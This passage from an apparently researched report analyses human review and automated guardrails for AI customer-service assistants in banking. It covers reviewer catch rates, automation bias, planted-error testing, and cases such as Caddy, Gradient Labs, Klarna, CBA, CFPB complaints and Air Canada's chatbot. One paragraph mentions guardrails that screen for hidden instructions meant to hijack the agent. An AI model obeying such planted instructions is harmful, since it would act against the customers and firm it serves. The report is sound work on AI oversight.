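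A mistaken belief about the error rate does more damage. In the queue with 5% errors, a reviewer who thought the rate was 0.5% would not check at all. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, not people, on financial briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer had the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs.

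A reviewer who wrongly clears a flagged case may remove the last chance to correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits in which AI flagged cases first and ordinary review covered only the rest. Failures to correct flagged errors weakened the combined review more than missed flags did, because ordinary review could still find an error that the AI had missed. A bank should therefore include cleared conversations in its random checks.

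### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Showing reviewers why the system flagged an item can help or harm, depending on what they see. Earlier research had found that free-form explanations increase reliance on wrong advice, while evidence that people can verify may reduce it, so Worledge and colleagues gave students quotations to check against the case file. In the tutoring experiment, written reasoning increased over-reliance and highlighted text had no notable effect. In Choi's study, adding a short rationale made no detectable difference to how closely pension savers followed the advice.

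For the £420 conversation, the screen should therefore show "I don't recognise this payment" next to the action log, which has no card block, instead of a paragraph on why the reply might be inadequate. If this halved the average time to find an error, the catch rate for 670 flags would rise from 51% to 76% in the search model. This increase is calculated, not measured, and the court experiment can't provide a measurement because it had no group that saw the AI's recommendations without quotations.

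Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. This should be especially useful for catching omissions, since *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a legal document doesn't show what is missing from it, so the reviewer has to redo the work to find out. A bank's reviewer could read the customer's message and the log and write "block card, open dispute, ask about rent" before seeing the three-day reply. The steps missing from the reply would then be hard to overlook.

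This takes longer, but if it raised r from 40% to 80%, the bank could spend up to twice as much on each review without raising the threshold. It doesn't remove the bias entirely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then received AI advice. After the advice, they abandoned a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25% in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.

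The wording of the task also affects how many errors people catch. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts intended to make people think harder about an AI system's writing plan. People missed the fewest errors with a prompt about the plan's assumptions and the most with a "what if" prompt, which was worse than no prompt. The differences were small, but a bank should test its own wording before adding another step to every review.

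Planting known errors has the most direct experimental support. Epping and colleagues ran a contest for 290 people on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. A third of the images people saw were examples with known answers, and people received feedback on how they labelled these. When 20% of the known examples were cancerous, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous images. When 50% were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the app.

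If a third of the example bank's 300 daily reviews were planted, reviewers would see only 200 real conversations. To stop as many errors as before, they would have to raise r by half, for example from 40% to 60%. The required gain would be smaller if the bank dropped the least valuable conversations from the queue. Planted errors also let a bank measure r. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The planted errors should include calm, plausible replies that leave out a necessary step.

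Asking reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no may also help. The researchers averaged nine people's estimates and corrected them using the known examples. This cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, even when only 20% of the known examples were cancerous. Few banks could afford nine reviewers per conversation, but they could try two or three on cases with very large losses.

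The evidence for limiting the queue is indirect because it comes from the search model, not from an experiment with reviewers. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. If the longer queue had contained every suspicious case, the shorter one would lead to more detections only if the analysts' catch rate, r, rose by more than a quarter, for example from 60% to above 75%. The review article doesn't report the analysts' catch rate, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

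### Whether mandatory oversight gives false reassurance

A law that requires human oversight can lead firms and customers to assume that someone will catch errors. *Better together* explains that, under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to be able to understand and respond to anomalies. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but not most customer-service chatbots. Walter (2023) objected that the Act did not account for human error in supervision, and argued for using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm.

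A European Commission study of hiring and lending decisions supports that objection. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one, and EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Professional duties do not guarantee careful checks either. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of invented legal citations by April 2026, involving 509 attorneys and 16 judges. This total does not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing.

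Defenders of human oversight point to cases that rules and models handle badly. HIIG, a German research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. Alain Otaegui of the European Banking Authority told Bloomberg, in the article The Business Times published, that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop" even where they could fully automate a process. Worledge and colleagues offer some experimental support. Students with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that people and the system made different mistakes. However, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

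Both sides can be right. Reviewers who catch only 40% of errors would still stop 72 a day at the example bank, but review gives false reassurance if the bank assumes it catches everything, for instance by letting the assistant make larger payments because a person approves each one. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring firms to measure their reviewers' catch rate with planted errors, rather than only show that a reviewer was present. Steps that software can take without judgement, such as blocking a card, don't depend on the catch rate, and automating them gives reviewers more time to find out, for example, whether the customer can pay the rent.

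## What deployed systems and reported failures show

Software can block a card without a person's help, but a firm still has to decide which of the other answers a person will check. The most cautious choice is to check all of them, which is how Caddy, an assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, started. Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities that give free advice in England and Wales. Its group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed Caddy with the UK government's Incubator for AI (i.AI).

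### A supervisor for every answer

When an adviser who is helping a client types a question into the office chat software, Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor edits the draft and approves or rejects it, as Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes. According to the software's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees only approved answers, or the supervisor's comments on a rejected one. The adviser, not Caddy, explains the answer to the client, so a second person can notice if it does not fit the case.

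i.AI ran a randomised trial that compared advisers who had Caddy with advisers who did not. The official summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of its answers were good enough to pass on without revision, and that generating, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice. They were also 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, which adds that the results come from more than 1,000 calls. That last measure is the adviser's opinion, since nobody followed up what happened to the clients.

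Accounts of the time saved differ. Stanford Law School says response times fell by 50%, from ten minutes to four, though that is a 60% fall. A Sky News report carried by More Radio says the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. Both suggest a large saving, but the first figure measures the wait for an answer and the second measures the whole call.

The 80% is the share of drafts that supervisors approved. Stanford Law School treats it as the share that were correct, but supervisors miss errors too. Suppose they rejected only faulty drafts and caught 80% of those. Since they rejected 20% of all drafts, 25% must have been faulty, and one in 16 of the approved answers would still contain a fault. If they caught only 40%, half of all drafts would have been faulty, and so would more than a third of the approved answers. Such a low catch rate seems unlikely for experienced supervisors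 working from two familiar websites, but only a second check of the approved answers could rule it out. Supervisors may also have revised correct drafts to add context, in which case the 80% understates Caddy's accuracy.

i.AI is open about the difficulty of such trials. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), its evaluation lead says that people in control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test. If that happened with Caddy, the trial would have understated its benefits. The approval rate has a different weakness, because it has no control group. It would mean more if supervisors had also marked answers written by people, without knowing which were which.

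Checking every answer made sense at that approval rate. If a quarter of the rejected drafts would have harmed a client, 5% of all drafts were harmful. A £4 review that catches 80% of errors is then worthwhile whenever more than £100 is at stake, as it often is in questions about benefits, debt and housing.

Reviewing every answer also gave Citizens Advice a verdict on each one, including those that looked safe. Stanford Law School attributes poor drafts to vague questions and to specialised welfare or debt cases that the two websites did not cover. A program could check for both before Caddy drafts anything. If 1,000 checked answers included 200 rejections, Citizens Advice would have enough labelled cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on misses, as in the earlier example with a 10% target.

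The drawback is that every draft has to wait for a supervisor's approval, even though SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), a write-up of a talk by the project's lead, lists reducing demands on supervisors among the tool's aims. Some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began to explore this for experienced staff.

Caddy now appears to be moving towards selective review. *Building better frontline services*, a later i.AI page, says that the tool sends answers for human checks "when needed", but doesn't explain how it decides which answers need one. The page also reports that more than 40 offices use Caddy and that it has a 90% approval rating, which measures advisers' opinion of the tool rather than the share of answers that supervisors approved.

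The team also hoped to build a store of fully vetted answers that advisers could use without review and that might later support a public chatbot. Each answer would need an expiry date, as a bank's policy pages do. It would also need a list of facts to confirm before use, because it is correct only for clients whose circumstances match.

Approval rates depend heavily on the task, as one debt charity's figures show. The Money Advice Trust had AI draft letters confirming what its advisers had told clients. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that, of more than 500 letters, just over 45% could go out unchanged and another 47% needed minimal edits. The letters did much worse than Caddy by the strict standard used for Caddy, but better if minimal edits count as success, since fewer than 8% needed more work. A firm that plans to drop universal review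 should record why reviewers change drafts, because a corrected deadline and a friendlier greeting both count as revisions.

### Checks on every turn at a digital bank

Gradient Labs' *Digital banking case study* describes selective review at an unnamed European bank with about 10 million users, too many for a supervisor to check every reply. Gradient Labs sells AI agents to financial firms, and its agent answers the bank's customers directly. Programs that the company calls guardrails screen each conversation before and after the agent responds. They check for signs of vulnerability, financial advice, complaints, sensitive information and hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. OpenAI, which supplies some of the models, says that at least 15 such checks run in parallel on every interaction.

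Gradient Labs' *Agent and customer guardrails* gives the example of a customer who urgently needs a bank statement because they are being evicted. An agent that only sent the statement would have answered the request and ignored the eviction. Like the message about the £420 payment, this one combines a routine request with a fact that changes what the bank should do. The case study lists pending transactions and payment disputes among the agent's most common subjects, and the £420 message falls under both.

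Checking every turn makes a false alarm more likely over a whole conversation. Suppose 15 independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless turns. Over five turns they run 75 times, so 53% of harmless conversations would be flagged at least once. To keep that share to 5%, each check could wrongly flag only about one harmless turn in 1,500. Real checks overlap, which lowers the share, but a bank that tests its detectors on single messages will still underestimate how many conversations they flag.

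Gradient Labs says its guardrails ran more than 9 million checks at the bank. The company doesn't publish the number of flags, handoffs or false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate the guardrails' recall or precision.

The vendor's main claim is a 98% quality score, compared with the 95% the bank expects of its human staff. The bank made its own assessment before launch, which is better than a vendor's test, but only the vendor has published the result. It is also unclear what the score measures. If it is a pass rate, about 5,600 of the 280,000 conversations the agent resolved failed. If it is an average mark, it doesn't show how many conversations went badly. The comparison with human staff may also be unfair, because the staff probably handle the harder cases that the agent passes on.

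According to the case study, those 280,000 resolved conversations were for about half a million customers, which is possible only if some customers shared a conversation. More likely, the agent served half a million people and resolved 280,000 of their conversations. If so, it resolved at most about 56% of conversations, and many of the rest may have gone to a person.

The bank introduced the agent in stages, starting with common questions, then adding payment problems and disputes, and only then letting it act on accounts. The first action it automated was ordering a replacement card, which the agent has done 10,000 times. The bank was in effect triaging by subject, and it could measure errors at each stage before the possible losses grew.

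### The handoff figures that firms publish

Banks seldom publish how often their assistants pass customers to a person, and none appears to have published a threshold for doing so. The figure usually published is a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the system settles alone. Gradient Labs claims 60% on the first day of a deployment and 80% to 90% once it matures. Bank of America said in 2024 that its assistant Erica gave more than 98% of users the answers they needed. In the Alibaba experiment, workers took over in 65% of the chats that the agent handled under supervision.

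These figures cannot be ranked because the firms count different things. Erica mostly handles simple requests such as finding a transaction, while Alibaba's workers watched the agent and could step in at any time. A firm may also count a conversation as resolved because the customer stopped typing. The £420 chat would then count as resolved, since the customer accepts the three-day reply and leaves.

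Regulators are better placed to collect comparable figures. The FCA's AI Live Testing programme, which began in 2025, helps firms test AI systems in real markets, and Hong Kong's banking regulator has run a test programme for generative AI since 2024. Neither appears to have published handoff rates, thresholds or false-alarm counts for a customer-facing assistant. The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025) covers two of the regulator's own pilots, separate from Live Testing, on using language models for consumer guidance.

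A regulator could ask each participant for the four counts in the earlier table on false positives and false negatives, with the unflagged column estimated from random checks. It could then publish the counts without naming the firms or revealing thresholds that fraudsters might exploit.

### When a firm misjudges the demand for people

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new voice bot on its enquiries line. These were half of the 90 cuts it planned, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. In August it reversed the decision and, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, confirmed that it had been wrong to call the roles redundant.

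Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) had expected its bot to remove 2,000 calls a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union, which had an interest in the jobs, took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then admitted that workloads had risen, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff, according to Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

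A rough calculation suggests that the plan was optimistic even on the bank's own forecast. If each agent spends 30 hours a week on calls and a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 fewer calls a week would save the work of about 11 people. To save the work of 45, each call would have to last about 40 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45. But a bot usually takes the short, simple calls first, so counting calls tends to overstate the staff time saved.

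None of these reports shows that the bot gave wrong answers or caused the extra calls. The case is evidence about staffing, which affects triage because the same people often answer calls and review flagged conversations. In the earlier search model, five reviewers sharing 670 flags a day caught 92 errors. Three reviewers would catch about 63 with the same detector. A bank should therefore wait until the demand for people has actually fallen before it cuts staff.

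In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human staff on customer satisfaction. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. Klarna kept using the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work of 853 agents.

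Klarna does not appear to have published error rates for either period, so it is unclear whether the assistant gave wrong answers or merely annoyed people. If quality fell while satisfaction scores stayed level, the scores did not reflect the decline. Klarna's remedy of making a person always available helps only customers who know they need one, and the customer with the £420 payment has no reason to ask.

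### Complaints about financial firms' chatbots

Some customers asked for a person and could not reach one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quoted several of their complaints in a 2023 report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*. Most bank chatbots at the time followed fixed menus or keywords, so some of these failures would be less likely now. For example, the CFPB warned that a chatbot might recognise a dispute only if the customer used certain words, but current language models recognise far more phrasings.

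In the clearest case, a customer reported a problem by chat, and the agent said the bank would open a dispute and provisionally credit the money within 48 hours. The next week, the bank had done neither. A second agent confirmed that the first had not opened a dispute and promised to open one, but it still hadn't appeared 48 hours later. It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were programs or people. Either way, a rule that checked the action log an hour after the first chat would have found that the dispute was missing.

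Another customer had a credit card payment due that day, and the assistant gave them the same useless answer twice. They expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. If the fee was $30 and a review cost $4 and caught 80% of errors, a review would be worth its cost once the chance of failure exceeded about 17%. After two failed answers, the chance that the third would also fail was surely higher than that. The deadline alone justified handing the case to a person earlier, because after midnight that person could only have refunded the fee.

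A third person had received a notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The chatbot repeatedly told them to log in, which they could not do because they had no account. A firm that triages only by account activity would miss this person. Both the denial of the debt and the chatbot's second request to log in should have triggered a review.

The hardest case to detect concerned a credit report. A mortgage company could not open a customer's report because it seemed to be frozen, but the chatbot told the customer it was not. The chatbot's answer matched the firm's record, so it would have passed a check against that record and probably received a high confidence score. The useful signal was that the customer and the mortgage company both contradicted the record. The customer had also been trying to reach a person for two weeks, but the firm would have noticed this only if it had linked the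 phone calls to the chat.

These judgements rest on what customers wrote afterwards, not on transcripts, and some customers may never have typed the sentence that revealed the problem into the chat. PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* reports that the CFPB found older customers and people whose first language is not English may get stuck in loops. A trigger that counts repeated answers should help them, because it does not depend on how well they explain the problem.

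The report repeats an industry estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction. At $4 a review, reviewing 17.5% of conversations would use up the whole saving, and reviewing the 6.7% that the example bank flags would use up about 38% of it. A bank can therefore afford selective review, unless it has already counted the whole saving in its budget and let the staff go.

The CFPB has not formally disowned its chatbot report, but it no longer promotes it. It has labelled the report's press release as archived and possibly outdated, though the report's own page has no such label at the top. In May 2025, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 guidance documents without disputing their content. The chatbot report is research and created no duties of its own, so the laws it discusses apply to banks regardless of the report's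 status.

### A bereaved passenger and a refund

The best-known chatbot dispute involves an airline. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which said that passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

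In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An employee had already admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline still did not refund the fare difference. Handing a customer over to an employee helps only if that employee has the authority to correct the mistake.

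Several signals were visible in this conversation. Moffatt was asking about a death in the family, which fits the usual definition of a vulnerable customer. The answer promised money back, and the linked page contradicted it. If a review cost C$4 and caught 80% of errors, it would be worth doing to avoid a loss of C$650.88 whenever the chance of error exceeded 0.8%. The airline could not have known the exact loss in advance, but it knew roughly what its fares cost.

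The table compares this case with the four complaints. It is an analysis made with hindsight, not a test of any real detector.

| Case | Strongest visible signal | Would a plausible rule have fired? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute promised but not opened | No dispute in the action log | Yes, within an hour |
| Card payment due that day | A deadline, then repeated answers | Yes, if the customer mentioned the date, otherwise after the second loop |
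| Debt notice with no account | A denial of the debt | Yes, if the program recognised the denial |
| Credit report that seemed frozen | A customer contradicting the record | Probably only if the firm linked several contacts |
| Air Canada refund | A linked page that said the opposite | Yes, if a program compared the answer with the page |

Tone is not the strongest signal in any of the five cases. The four people who complained to the CFPB were clearly frustrated by then, but in each case a more specific signal was available earlier. Nothing suggests that Moffatt was angry during the chat, since the answer was welcome news.

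### Which mistakes become public

Simple rules probably catch a smaller share of all failures than of the cases in that table, which became public because a customer noticed the mistake, could describe it and cared enough to pursue it. Suppose the example bank's detector misses 20 conversations with errors a day. If a quarter of those customers notice the error and a fifth of those who notice complain, the bank hears about one. The other 19 probably include more calm conversations with plausible answers, and the visible signals would catch fewer of those.

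Needless handoffs are even harder to see, because customers rarely complain to regulators about them and they don't end up in court. The five cases therefore can't show a rule's precision, meaning the share of the answers it flags that needed review. A rule that sent every mention of a deadline to a person would have caught the late card payment, but it might also have flagged thousands of routine questions about when a bill is due.

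Success stories are biased toward good results because vendors choose which customers to write about and which figures to print. OpenAI benefits when a company that uses its models looks successful. Klarna published its most impressive numbers after one month. Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public because a union challenged it, and a bank without a strong union might have made the same mistake without the public finding out.

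This problem affects Caddy's early pilot less because supervisors judged every answer, whether or not a client would have noticed an error. A bank could collect similar evidence on a smaller scale by having staff check every answer on one subject, such as card disputes, for a month while the detector ran silently. The bank would then know how many of the detector's flags were needed and how many errors it had missed, without waiting for complaints.
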